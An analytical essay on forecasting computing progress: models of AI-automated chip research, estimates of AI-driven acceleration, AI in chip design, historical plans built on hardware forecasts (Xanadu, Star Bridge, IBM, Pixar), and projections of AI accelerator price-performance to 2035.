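Bloom and colleagues found that research effort rose 18-fold over 43 years, so g_H is about 6.7% a year, compounded continuously. Doubling every two years makes g_S about 35% a year. Nobody has measured α, but if it is 0.3, φ is 0.3 + 0.7 × 6.7/35, or about 0.43.

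If computers take over the human work without at first changing the pace, R becomes proportional to S, so the growth rate becomes proportional to S^(1−φ), or S^0.57. Because φ is below 1, every improvement in the chips raises the growth rate, and each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the last. The table shows other cases, all starting from a doubling time of two years.

| Case | φ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
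|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's simple model | 0 | 50% | 2.9 years |
| α = 0 | 0.19 | 57% | 3.6 years |
| α = 0.3 | 0.43 | 68% | 5 years |
| α = 0.6 | 0.68 | 80% | 8 years |
| α = 0.9 | 0.92 | 95% | 15 years |
| Kurzweil's reply of 2001 | 1 | 100% | 20 years |

Yudkowsky's model is the special case in which computers contributed nothing in the past and human effort never grew. Tyler objected to the first assumption, and Hanson found that the model omitted growth in the research workforce, among other standard items. Allowing for past computer contributions and workforce growth raises φ and slows the acceleration, but does not remove it.

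Wallace's account of the past also fits the model, since rising difficulty cancels out the growing help from computers until they take over the research. Yudkowsky's claim about the period after the takeover fits too, because computers, whose research effort grows as fast as chip performance, replace human effort that grew by 6.7% a year. Progress would continue at its old pace only if computers had already been doing all the research, or if human effort had grown as fast as chip performance.

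The result depends mostly on α. Using the 8-fold and 26-fold estimates of research effort instead of the 18-fold one moves φ only between 0.40 and 0.45. The more computers contributed in the past, the smaller the gain from handing them the rest of the work. In this model, computers a hundred times as fast multiply the research input by 100^α. Yudkowsky's guess that they would shorten 18 months to 17 implies an α of about 0.01, while Jed's first description, in which progress was almost proportional to computing power, implies an α close to 1. Yudkowsky's view that computers did little for Intel therefore supports his forecast about machine researchers. If Jed had been right about all chip research, the old trend would have been a better guide to the future.

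### Factories and experiments

So far the illustration has treated research as only thinking and computing, but chip researchers also need trial wafers, measuring equipment and factories. Suppose these physical inputs have a share β in research, grew as fast as human effort before computers took over, and stop growing once computers do everything else. φ is still 0.43, but research input now rises only in proportion to S^(1−β). Progress then accelerates if β is below 0.57, but slows down if β is 0.6.

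A fixed stock of equipment is a pessimistic assumption, because firms that earn more can build more, though this takes capital and time. A reader of Yudkowsky's post pointed out that chip factories are very expensive and that Intel depends on the rest of the economy, so faster design would have a limited effect.

The formula is also optimistic in one respect, because it lets extra thinking make up for a shortage of experiments, and some steps may have no substitute. If trial wafers took up one year of a two-year generation, and nobody could shorten that year, faster thinking could at best halve the length of the generation. Yudkowsky proposed applying his equation to the speed of sensors and robotic hands if those turned out to be the limiting resource. The forecast then depends on how quickly that equipment improves.

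### Estimates for the chip-technology loop

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) of the research group Forethought distinguished three feedback loops through which AI could help produce better AI. For each loop, they estimated how likely progress was to accelerate once AI did all the work, and how far it could go before reaching physical limits. They measured this progress in "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for improvements in software.

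| Feedback loop | What AI improves | Main delay | Chance of acceleration | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data and training methods | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 10 trillion-fold |
| Chip technology | The quality of AI chips | Many months to adapt factories and make a stock of new chips | 65% | A million-fold |
| Chip production | The number of AI chips, using robots to build and run factories | Years to build a factory | 80% | 100,000-fold, or more with solar power from space |

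The second loop, the one that bears on Moore's law, covers all the thinking done by researchers at companies such as the chip designer Nvidia, TSMC, and ASML, which makes the machines that print chips. A million-fold gain is about twenty doublings, or forty years of progress at one doubling every two years.

The 65% comes from a quantity called r. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) defines r as the number of times output doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. In the illustration above, r is 1/φ.

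For the price-performance of chips, they started from a historical r of about 5. They lowered it to 3 on the assumption that human thinking makes up 60% of research input, then doubled it to 6 because better chips also let developers train more capable AI researchers. They reduced it to about 4 because the easiest improvements come first, then cut it further by an unspecified amount in deference to experts who think current chip technology is near its limits. They concluded that r was still comfortably above 1.

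An r of 5 corresponds to a φ of 0.2, almost exactly what the illustration gives if computers contributed nothing in the past. With α at 0.3, r is 2.3, and 60% of that is 1.4. If the historical estimate of research input omitted the growth in computing, as Bloom and colleagues' measure largely does, the safety margin is smaller than it looks. In that case, the doubling from 3 to 6 matters a great deal, and it depends on how much better models get at chip research as they become more capable. Davidson and colleagues described their work as a rough research note, and their probabilities don't account for human obstacles such as regulation.

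They expected AI to take over software research before chip research. Chip engineers often pass their knowledge from master to apprentice, so there is less of it to train a model on. Their tasks are also more varied, and checking a new idea may require a physical experiment.

### AI in chip design

The longest-running dispute about AI in chip design concerns macro placement, the step where designers position large blocks such as memories. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced Google's method, in which a program places the blocks one at a time and learns from a score based on wire length and crowding. Google's researchers compared it with layouts that a design team had refined over several weeks using commercial software. In 2021 they reported in *Nature* that the method took under six hours and matched or beat human designers on all the main measures.

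Other researchers, including some at Google, doubted that the company's method improved on older software. Simulated annealing, a decades-old alternative, makes random changes to a layout and accepts changes for the worse less and less often as it runs. A 2022 study at Google found that simulated annealing did better when properly set up, and a university team then reached a similar conclusion. *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) defended Google's method, objecting that the university team had skipped the pre-training, used too little computing power, possibly stopped before the program had finished learning, and tested it on outdated manufacturing technologies.

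Cheng, Kahng and colleagues answered these objections in a version of *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) that covers events up to November 2025. They used a model that Google had already trained, doubled the suggested number of training rounds, increased the number of processes collecting data from 26 to 256, and added designs for 7-nanometre technology. Simulated annealing and human experts still produced better results than Google's latest version, with substantially fewer resources.

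This is strong evidence against the original claim of superiority, but it is not conclusive, because Google has not released all its data and code, and Cheng and colleagues deliberately left out newer variants that combine reinforcement learning with other placement methods. The dispute also shows why Tyler's objection matters in practice. Computers were already helping with placement, so a new AI method speeds up chip design only if it beats the software engineers would otherwise use.

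The systems of 2026 do much more of the work. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* describes AI agents that write the code specifying a chip, run the design software, study the results, make changes and try again. In August, Architect Labs announced a chip designed almost entirely by AI. At the end of September, human engineers still generally chose the architecture, the basic plan of what a chip does and how it does it.

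By November AI agents had done that too. Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, reports on Frostbite, a processor that did 4.59 times as much work per watt as an in-order core in tests before manufacture. An in-order core is a simple processor that executes instructions in sequence, so faster and more elaborate processors would be harder to beat. On the 15 workloads that AI had not tuned, Frostbite did 3.83 times as much work per watt.

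Design has also become faster. OpenAI and Broadcom designed an AI chip called Jalapeño in about nine months, compared with the usual 18 to 24, according to Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026). Express Computer's *Cadence unveils fully autonomous virtual engineer for chip design, powered by NVIDIA* (2026) describes an AI agent made by Cadence, one of the three companies that dominate design automation. The agent cuts a round of verification from a typical five weeks to less than a day.

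Thousands of Nvidia engineers already use billions of hours of computing a year for verification, according to the same article. That is very roughly a million hours per engineer, but we can't infer α from that ratio, because an hour of computing costs, and usually contributes, far less than an hour of an engineer's time.

A forecaster cannot simply combine these speed-ups. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026) points out that companies measure different tasks against different baselines. The agents still depend on older design software to check each proposal, so the work cannot take less time than those checks.

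Even the nine-month schedule is a one-time saving, like the single bond, unless the finished chips help engineers design the next ones even faster. These results all concern chip design, not manufacturing processes, so they are more relevant to price-performance than to transistor counts.

### A measured speed-up in software

The best evidence that AI can speed up a whole field of research comes from AI development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining internal data at the AI company Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

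That estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to using AI in research, though it considered this figure very uncertain too. It was confident that faster growth in the computing used for training was not the cause. The true acceleration could be smaller, because the estimate relies on tasks that are easy to check and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't examine all the reasoning.

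This resembles the kind of case that Yudkowsky looked for in 2008. Extending the earlier trend would have predicted about half the actual progress. The forecaster Ryan Greenblatt, reasoning from causes, correctly expected AI to speed up progress but underestimated how much. He had predicted a speedup of only 15 to 30% in 2026, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

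The company as a whole also sped up much less than its employees thought they had individually. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, employees using the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers little weight, partly because a gain for one person does not translate into the same gain for the company. Researchers still directed the work, and training runs still took time.

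Software progress could double in speed without chip progress doing the same, because a software team can try an idea as soon as it has enough computing power, while a chip team may have to wait for trial wafers or a refitted factory.

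## How plans built on computing forecasts turned out

Wallace cited Xanadu and Star Bridge as plans that failed because they departed from Moore's law. He also claimed that people who simply extrapolated the graph had succeeded, but gave no examples. The two failures support his argument only if a hardware forecast shaped each plan and an error in that forecast helped cause the plan to fail.

### Xanadu

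Ted Nelson, a writer and film-maker who was not a programmer, began designing what became Xanadu in 1960, as a graduate student at Harvard. He later coined the word "hypertext" for writing that readers can explore by following links. Over the next decade or so, the design grew into a plan for a worldwide library in which each text would exist only once. An author who quoted a passage would point to the original instead of copying it, and the original's owner would receive a payment.

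Nelson's *A File Structure for the Complex* (1965) listed cost as one of three obstacles and described it as "down considerably". A small computer with a screen and mass memory by then cost $37,000, which was less than a secretary's pay over the machine's working life, and several people could share it. But this remark was about current prices and concerned the files of an office or a dozen scholars.

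The world library needed far more computing capacity than its programmers had, according to *The Curse of Xanadu* (Wolf, 1995), a magazine history based on interviews with the participants. In 1972 they had a demonstration running on a rented computer, but Nelson ran out of money and had to return the machine. The computer they bought around 1979 had a 10-megabyte disk and 128 kilobytes of memory, and computers of that kind could barely edit and search a single book. Wolf thought that Nelson was able to go on only because he knew so little about advanced software.

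Anyone who had read the graph in 1979 would have advised the Xanadu group to wait, because if computing per dollar doubled every 18 months, the same money would buy 64 times as much computing in 1988. The group was poor until that year, when Autodesk, a successful maker of design software, bought 80% of the project. Autodesk's founder, John Walker (1988), allowed 18 months for the first version and announced that Xanadu would be a product by 1989 and begin to change the world by 1995.

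According to Wolf, the programmers then had all the computing power they wanted. They sent an early version of the central software to test users, who found that it didn't work. New lead programmers threw away the old code and started again in a different programming language. A colleague translated their prototypes into a faster language, but they often changed the design before he could finish. They had no particular customer in mind. Autodesk's share price collapsed early in 1992, and the company dropped Xanadu that August. Mark Miller, one of the lead programmers, insisted that they had been six months from finishing.

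By then Tim Berners-Lee had created the World Wide Web, which ran on computers of the same period. The Web left out most of what made Xanadu difficult. It lets people copy texts freely, and readers can't add links to other people's pages. So hardware mattered to Xanadu, because Nelson's design needed more from it than a simpler design would have. A programmer who worked on the system after Autodesk left found it far from fast. But Wolf's account emphasizes quarrels, endless redesign and the lack of a customer much more than slow machines, and it contains no forecast that computers would improve faster or slower than the trend.

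Walker's record complicates Wallace's argument, because Walker also relied on graphs. In another talk, he described his method as "projecting readily predictable trends forward". He had started Autodesk believing that personal computers were ready for design work, and its sales grew from $17,000 in 1982 to more than $79 million in 1987. When he introduced Xanadu, he similarly judged that the time for hypertext had come. He was broadly right about that too, but he had backed the wrong system.

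Historians also disagree about whether to call Xanadu a failure. Stevens (2023), in *Code and Critique*, argues that Nelson cared less about code than about showing how computers could free people to write and communicate, and that Xanadu was mainly a model of this. That is a reasonable way to judge Nelson's influence, but Xanadu still missed Walker's schedule.

### Star Bridge's hypercomputers

Star Bridge Systems, a small company in Utah, made a forecast far above the trend. It built computers from field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits a user can rearrange after manufacture. An ordinary processor has a fixed set of instructions, but Kent Gilson, the company's chief technology officer, wanted to rearrange the FPGAs' circuits thousands of times a second so that the machine always had the best hardware for its current task.

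Yudkowsky forwarded the company's announcement to a mailing list (Yudkowsky 1999, *computing breakthrough*). The announcement described a desktop machine with 280 FPGAs that was up to 60,000 times as fast as a 350 MHz personal computer. Licences started at $26 million. The headline figure of 12.8 trillion operations a second came from adding 4-bit numbers, which can represent only sixteen values. The speed fell to 3.8 trillion with what were apparently 16-bit numbers. The company compared these figures with those of an IBM supercomputer, although the tests were different.

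Four months later, Gilson predicted a $1,000 version within 18 months. In Brownstein (1999), *a $1000 supercomputer?*, he said that its price-performance would be a thousand times better than that of personal computers at the time. A thousandfold gain is about ten doublings, which take 15 years at 18 months each. On the company's most flattering figures, the existing $26 million hypercomputer was as fast as 60,000 PCs, which works out at $433 for each PC's worth of speed. If a PC cost about $1,000, the hypercomputer was only a little over twice as good value.

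The forecast shaped the business plan. Gilson said that a small company couldn't sell enough cheap computers to support itself, so Star Bridge would start with the expensive ones. He expected to sell hundreds of them a year. A hundred sales at the full price would have brought in $2.6 billion. According to the reporter William Fellows, the first delivery went to an internet search company that Gilson co-owned with Star Bridge's president.

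No $1,000 supercomputer had appeared by November 2001, well after the 18 months were up. *Startup revisits reconfigurable computing* (Wirbel, 2001) reported that Star Bridge was then preparing to ship a model called the HAL-15. NASA's Langley Research Center took one, which *You Can Call Me HAL* (Roberts) described as 2,000 times as fast as a "Pentium 800". By 2003 the company's prices started at $175,000, according to *Super-Cheap Supercomputing?* (Kurzweil Library, 2003).

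Software seems to have held the machines back more than chips did. Gilson admitted to Fellows that the system had been hard to program before the company finished its own language, Viva. *Starbridge Hypercomputers Complement Linux Clusters* (2004) presents a less ambitious product, an add-on for ordinary computers. Customers with many existing programs would move only the heaviest calculations to it. This was a sensible use for FPGAs, but it meant giving up the idea that they would replace the processor.

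Star Bridge is therefore a fair example of what Wallace meant. Gilson had a causal argument for a sudden jump, but he left out the work of rewriting everyone's software, and the jump did not come. However, he was promoting his own invention, so his forecast is weak evidence of how well disinterested causal reasoning can work.

### Bets that silicon would stall

The largest candidate for a plan based on slower progress, which neither of Wallace's examples is, is IBM's attempt to build a computer from Josephson junctions. A Josephson junction consists of a thin barrier between two superconductors, which are materials that carry current without resistance when very cold. It switches quickly and gives off very little heat. IBM began studying such computers in 1964, and two years later its researchers demonstrated a logic circuit that worked in less than a billionth of a second. Physics Today's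 *Josephson computer technology* explains that this speed was very attractive because it suggested that the junctions could compete with semiconductors.

According to IEEE Spectrum's *Will the NSA Finally Build Its Superconducting Spy Computer?*, IBM's main superconducting computer programme ran for more than ten years and cost about $250 million in recent dollars. The engineers made great progress, partly by replacing some of the lead in their junctions with niobium, which made the junctions more reliable. But executives were not convinced that the finished machine would beat the silicon computers expected by the time it was ready. They closed the programme in 1983, before it had built one.

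There is little evidence that IBM was betting on a slowdown. *Superconducting computing*, an encyclopedia article, says that people justified the heavy spending partly by expecting Moore's law to level off soon. But the early attraction was speed, and a device faster than current silicon can look worthwhile to someone who hasn't considered how silicon will improve. Either way, the plan could succeed only if silicon stayed behind until the new technology matured.

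General Electric and most of its competitors had already given up on the cryotron, an earlier superconducting switch, in the early 1960s. A participant quoted in Physics Today's *Between research and development* recalled that he foresaw the end of cryotrons once he understood what silicon integrated circuits could do at room temperature.

The encyclopedia article gives a reason for IBM's defeat that has little to do with forecasting. IBM bore nearly all the cost of improving Josephson devices, while companies all over the world were paying to improve silicon. To overtake a technology that many others are improving, a rival needs a very large initial advantage or funding to match theirs.

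Interest in superconducting computers returned when heat became the main problem for silicon chips. Communications of the ACM reports that IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, began to support them as a long-term answer to the power and cooling needs of supercomputers. The agency lowered its expectations during the four-year programme, according to the same report. By then, American researchers had made chips with more than 70,000 Josephson junctions. Intel's processors had passed that number of transistors in the early 1980s.

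### A film studio that waited

Pixar is the best-documented case of a company that timed its plans to Moore's law. In *How Pixar Used Moore's Law to Predict the Future*, co-founder Alvy Ray Smith (2013) recalls that in the late 1970s he and Ed Catmull, the other founder, estimated that a computer-animated feature film would take years of computing and billions of dollars. They knew the cost would fall, but they couldn't set a date for making one because they didn't yet understand film-making well enough to say how much computing a film needed.

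By the mid-1980s, Alvy Ray Smith's group at Lucasfilm had a sponsor for a computer-animated film and a story about a monkey with godlike powers. When Smith worked out the figures for the contract, he found that computing was still too slow and too expensive, and he had to withdraw. His rule was that everything good about computers improves tenfold every five years, or doubles about every 18 months. He concluded from this that the group should wait five years before starting a film. The group became a separate company, Pixar, in 1986 and built hardware in the meantime. About five years after the cancelled deal, Disney approached Pixar to make *Toy Story*, which came out in 1995.

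Smith's rule implies that computing became roughly 2,000 times cheaper between the first estimate and the finished film, enough to reduce a cost of $1 billion to $500,000. Even so, the studio did not wait until the computing was easy, and each frame took seven hours to compute on average (Smith 1998, *The Stuff of Dreams*).

Smith's forecast combined an outside trend, taken from the graph, with an estimate of how much computing a film would need. He could make that estimate only by working out the details of the production. Such detailed plans usually make forecasters too optimistic, but this one led him to cancel a deal he wanted in the mid-1980s.

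Smith thinks Moore's law shows the fastest rate at which a large group of people can innovate, because engineers must reach each level before they can imagine the next and every step has to pay for itself. That would explain why Star Bridge couldn't skip ten doublings. It would also support Yudkowsky, since a limit on human innovation need not apply to other minds.

He was less careful when he used the rule later. In 1998 he extended it for another 10 to 15 years, expecting a 100- to 1,000-fold improvement. He mentioned that the doubling time might lengthen to two years, so that a tenfold gain would take about 6.5 years, but chose to ignore this. Over 15 years, the slower doubling would have reduced his 1,000-fold gain to about 200-fold.

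### When waiting finishes a calculation sooner

Scientists with a very long calculation face a simpler version of Pixar's decision. They can buy a computer today, or wait and buy a faster one for the same money. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, worked out when waiting is better. The mathematics is sound, though the paper is partly a joke. It suggests spending the wait at the beach, and according to a footnote it was written in two days.

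Suppose that the speed a fixed budget buys doubles every 18 months, and that the calculation would take N months on a computer bought today. After a wait of s months, a new computer is 2^(s/18) times as fast. The total time until the result is:

T = s + N × 2^(−s/18)

Each extra month of waiting adds a month to the first term and shortens the second. If the calculation would now take r months, another month of waiting shortens it by about r × ln 2/18 months. Waiting pays as long as that is more than one month, which means as long as r is greater than 18/ln 2, or about 26 months. The scientists should therefore wait until the calculation would take 26 months and then start. The best wait is:

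s = 26 × ln(N/26)

A calculation that would take less than 26 months should begin at once. Gottbrath and colleagues' example would take 41.2 months if started now, and the best wait for it is a year. The other rows of this table come from the formula.

| Time on today's computer | Best wait | Computing time after the wait | Total | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 0 | 24 months | 24 months | 0 |
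| 41.2 months | 12 months | 26 months | 38 months | 3 months |
| 5 years | 22 months | 26 months | 48 months | 12 months |
| 10 years | 40 months | 26 months | 66 months | 54 months |
| 100 years | 100 months | 26 months | 126 months | about 90 years |

The forecast matters most near the threshold. If speed doubles every 24 months, scientists who wait a year to start the 41.2-month calculation finish about two days earlier than if they had started at once. If it doubles every three years, they finish three and a half months later. Waiting is much safer for the ten-year calculation. Scientists who wait 40 months to start it still finish two years early with a three-year doubling time, and they lose time only if doubling takes longer than about 5.7 years. *Simulations* (2012) does the same arithmetic in years and warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point.

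Such a failure had already affected some calculations. After clock speeds levelled off in 2004, new computers gained most of their speed from extra cores. Scientists whose programs could not split their work across cores would have gained far less by waiting than the formula predicts.

The model also assumes that the scientists buy only once and do nothing useful while they wait. If they can afford to buy a new computer later and move a half-finished calculation to it, they should usually start immediately. Early results are also valuable in themselves. *Computational Asteroseismology*, a study of vibrating stars, cites the 26-month rule and describes a parallel computer its researchers built for the project. Processor speeds quadrupled soon afterwards, and a smaller, cheaper machine could have matched it. But the original had already made their method practical, and the researchers were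 not ashamed of having built it.

The formula fits software projects badly, because programmers take about as long to write code on a fast computer as on a slow one. Xanadu's team could have spent the 1980s finishing a small system while waiting for hardware that could run the large one. Walker had promised a similar plan in 1988, with small systems first and the global library later.

### How far the record supports Wallace

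Pixar and Star Bridge fit Wallace's claim, and IBM's programme probably does. Xanadu doesn't, because a better hardware forecast would not have saved it after 1988. Intel's NetBurst design is evidence against the claim. Its planners extrapolated the trend in clock speeds, which ended while transistor counts kept growing. They could have foreseen the problem by calculating power use, which is causal reasoning.

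These few cases can't establish a success rate, and they weren't chosen at random. Smith wrote about Pixar's patience because the film got made. A studio that also waited five years but ran out of money would have been less likely to publish an essay about it. Journalists wrote about Xanadu and Star Bridge because their promises were so large. Most technology companies presumably assume that computers will keep getting cheaper at about the usual rate, and many of them fail for ordinary reasons. Wallace's claim leaves these companies out. A fair test would start from business plans that stated a hardware forecast, chosen before anyone knew how the businesses had done.

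Even if such a test favoured the graph, the reason might be money. A company that plans on the normal pace of silicon benefits from the whole chip industry's research, while one that bets against silicon has to improve its own technology faster than the industry improves silicon. The second company would be at a disadvantage even if its forecasters were just as good. A small firm therefore has a practical reason to follow the graph, whether or not trend extrapolation forecasts more accurately.

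A large firm can reasonably bet on something it thinks unlikely. IBM spent $250 million on its Josephson project over more than ten years, an average of less than $25 million a year. If silicon had stalled, a working alternative could have been worth many times that to the world's biggest computer maker. The project was a kind of insurance, so the fact that silicon kept improving does not show that funding it was a mistake. To judge the decision, one would need to know how likely IBM's managers thought a stall was at the time, and how much they thought a Josephson computer would be worth if it happened.

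## What each method forecasts for AI hardware

AI systems run mostly on accelerators, chips built to do many multiplications at once. Most spending on accelerators goes to Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), while Google and Amazon design their own chips. Trend extrapolation and causal models can both forecast how much of this computing a dollar will buy at the end of 2030 and of 2035. A shortage of memory chips in 2026 provides an early test of both methods.

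### Extending the trend

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, measured the price-performance of the accelerators sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. It divided their combined peak performance by what buyers spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. Price-performance rose by 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36–66%), doubling every 1.7 years.

Price-performance grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Twelve quarters with one big jump are weak evidence of a trend, but a longer comparison gives the same rate. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 of 2016, an improvement of 49% a year.

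At the end of 2025, a dollar bought about 175 billion 8-bit operations per second. If the trend continues, a dollar will buy 7.3 times as much at the end of 2030 and 54 times as much at the end of 2035. Epoch AI's interval covers only the uncertainty in the growth rate, so a forecaster must also allow for future shocks. With three past yearly changes and the volatility of transistor costs (K = 0.24), Farmer and Lafond's error formula gives a standard deviation of a factor of 2.4 in 2030 and 4.9 in 2035. One standard deviation either way gives ranges of roughly 3- to 18-fold in 2030 and 11- to 260-fold in 2035. About three-quarters of the variance in 2035 arises because the record is so short.

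The forecast also depends on the measure used. Epoch AI had earlier found that leading AI chips became 30% more cost-effective each year, which would mean only a 14-fold gain by 2035. Growth in peak performance can also differ from growth in useful work. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

The table extends three of Epoch AI's trends. The energy figure comes from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) and the sales figure from its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026.

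| Quantity | Growth per year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar | 49% | 7.3-fold | 54-fold |
| Computing per unit of energy | 40% | 5.4-fold | 29-fold |
| Computing power of the chips sold each quarter | 150% | 98-fold | 9,500-fold |

Borkar's method of checking whether several trends can all continue also applies here. If sales of computing power grow 2.5-fold a year and price-performance grows 1.49-fold, spending must grow by about 68% a year. Buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025. At that growth rate, they would spend $3.2 trillion a year by the end of 2030 and $43 trillion a year by the end of 2035, more than the United States' economic output in 2025.

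So sales growth has to slow well before 2035. It has already slowed once, from about 6-fold in 2023. Funding is also getting tighter. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a June 2026 finding that capital spending at five large cloud companies was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Slower sales growth would also slow gains in price-performance if falling costs depend on growing production, as in Wright's law, but otherwise it might not.

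### What makes up the price of an AI chip

A causal forecast can start from what a chip costs to make. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates the cost of the parts in a Blackwell GPU that reportedly sells for $30,000 to $40,000. The last column assumes a price of $35,000.

| Part | Cost | Share of price |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | $2,900 | 8% |
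| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | 3% |
| Good parts lost when packaging fails | about $1,000 | 3% |
| Logic chips | $900 | 3% |
| Everything else in the module | about $500 | 1% |
| Gap between manufacturing cost and price | about $28,600 | 82% |

High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked DRAM chips placed beside the processor, and advanced packaging is the process that joins them. When people use Moore's law to forecast AI computing, they usually apply it to the transistors in the logic chips. Those chips account for only 14% of the cost of making a B200.

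Denser logic would still help, because the same area could do more work. Epoch AI estimates that a wafer for the B200's logic costs $17,000 and that about 60% of the chips on it work. At the density of Nvidia's older H100, which uses a similar process, a billion working transistors cost about $6. The 2022 industry roadmap projected that the spacing between transistor gates would shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. If everything shrank by that proportion in both directions, density would rise by about 60%, whereas doubling every two years would raise it about 180-fold over the same fifteen years. If the price of a wafer also rose by 60%, transistors would not get cheaper.

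Stacking transistors in layers could help much more. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* cites an estimate that a 20- to 100-fold gain in density is likely achievable, depending on how well stacking works. Its own model leaves stacking out. The model relates the performance of 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 to two causes, the size of their transistors and the number of processing cores. It then extends both until transistors can't shrink further, at a median date of 2030, and cores can't use fewer transistors, at a median date of 2033. Performance stops improving somewhere between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 operations per second on 32-bit numbers. (The article also gives a limit of 10^22 to 10^23 operations per dollar, but that appears to be what one such GPU would do in three years, whatever it cost.)

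The model also leaves out tensor cores, circuits specialised for the matrix arithmetic in AI. With these, the H100 already does almost 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI later found that the raw speed of GPUs had risen by only about 20% a year, and that tensor cores and shorter number formats had added further gains. The omission is a good example of Wallace's complaint that causal models include only the causes their builders think of.

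Shorter number formats use fewer bits for each number, so a chip can process more numbers at once, with less precision. Epoch AI's price-performance measure multiplies operations by their bit width, so it stays the same when a chip switches from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers and does twice as many operations. Developers whose models tolerate 4-bit numbers would therefore gain another factor of two on top of the 49% trend. Epoch AI found that new formats took three to four years to spread. This source of progress is running out, as Moore thought "cleverness" was in 1975. The length of a 4-bit format can be halved only twice before it reaches one bit.

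### How close present chips are to their energy limits

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient present chip technology could become. (CMOS is the standard way of building digital circuits from silicon transistors.) They counted two uses of energy:

energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × W × V²

The first term is the energy Q to switch one transistor, multiplied by the number of switches N. The second is the energy to charge the wires, where C is the capacitance per unit length, L the average wire length, W the number of wires charged, and V the voltage. Ho and colleagues gave each quantity a range and drew thousands of random combinations. The middle result was an efficiency about 200 times that of the H100. In their plain-language summary, they put the room for improvement at 50 to 1,000 times.

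If efficiency keeps rising by 40% a year from the H100's launch in 2022, chips will reach the low estimate around 2034 and the middle one around 2038. Other estimates put the limit much closer. A 2023 talk from Sandia National Laboratories put individual conventional CMOS devices about a factor of 10 from their limits, a gap the same growth would close by about 2030. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a typical floor of 100 femtojoules per operation, about a seventh of the H100's 700, and finds that progress is already flattening.

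Much of the disagreement may come from assumptions about voltage. Ho and colleagues allowed it to fall as low as 0.1 volts, although chips now use about 0.7 and the roadmap projected 0.6. The energy needed to charge the wires depends on the square of the voltage, so going from 0.6 to 0.1 volts reduces it by a factor of 36. But the thermal leakage that stopped voltage from falling in the 2000s would also be a problem at 0.1 volts. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) describes voltage scaling as effectively over, although each generation still saves some energy by reducing capacitance. The lower estimates therefore deserve more weight than the 200-fold figure alone would suggest.

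A dollar would buy more computing by 2035 even under a strict limit on energy efficiency, because most of the money goes to hardware. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 uses about $3,000 of electricity in five years, a tenth of its price. If both the price and efficiency trends continue, a dollar spent on hardware and electricity together will buy about 110 times as much computing in 2035 as it did with an H100 at its 2025 price. If efficiency stops at ten times the H100's, it will buy about 56 times as much.

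Moving data uses more energy than arithmetic. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for fetching 64 bits from separate memory chips, compared with a few picojoules for a calculation. Those values are for an older 45-nanometre technology. Ho and colleagues give a newer figure of about 5 picojoules per bit, or roughly 320 for 64 bits, which is still far more than the arithmetic needs. Designers therefore pay for memory placed close to the processor.

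### Where the forecasts part

Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of the component cost of AI chips at the beginning of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. Logic stayed at 13 to 14%. A simple calculation shows what this could do to price-performance. Suppose that each unit of computing goes on needing as much memory as now, and that prices stay in proportion to costs. Then:

gain in computing per dollar = 100 / (63m + 37p)

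Here m is the cost of memory per unit of computing, and p is the cost of all the other parts per unit of computing. Each is a multiple of its value at the end of 2025. If the other parts follow the 49% trend, p falls to 1/7.3 in 2030 and 1/54 in 2035.

The research firm TrendForce expects memory supplies to stay tight through 2027, according to The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*. Most rows of the table therefore keep the cost of memory flat until the end of that year. The 36% rate is the average yearly fall in DRAM prices that Farmer and Lafond measured, and the 20% rate is an assumed slower recovery.

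| Assumption | Gain by end of 2030 | Gain by end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Trend extrapolation | 7.3-fold | 54-fold |
| Memory never gets cheaper | 1.5-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Memory flat to 2027, then 20% cheaper each year | 2.7-fold | 9-fold |
| Memory flat to 2027, then 36% cheaper each year | 4.6-fold | 41-fold |
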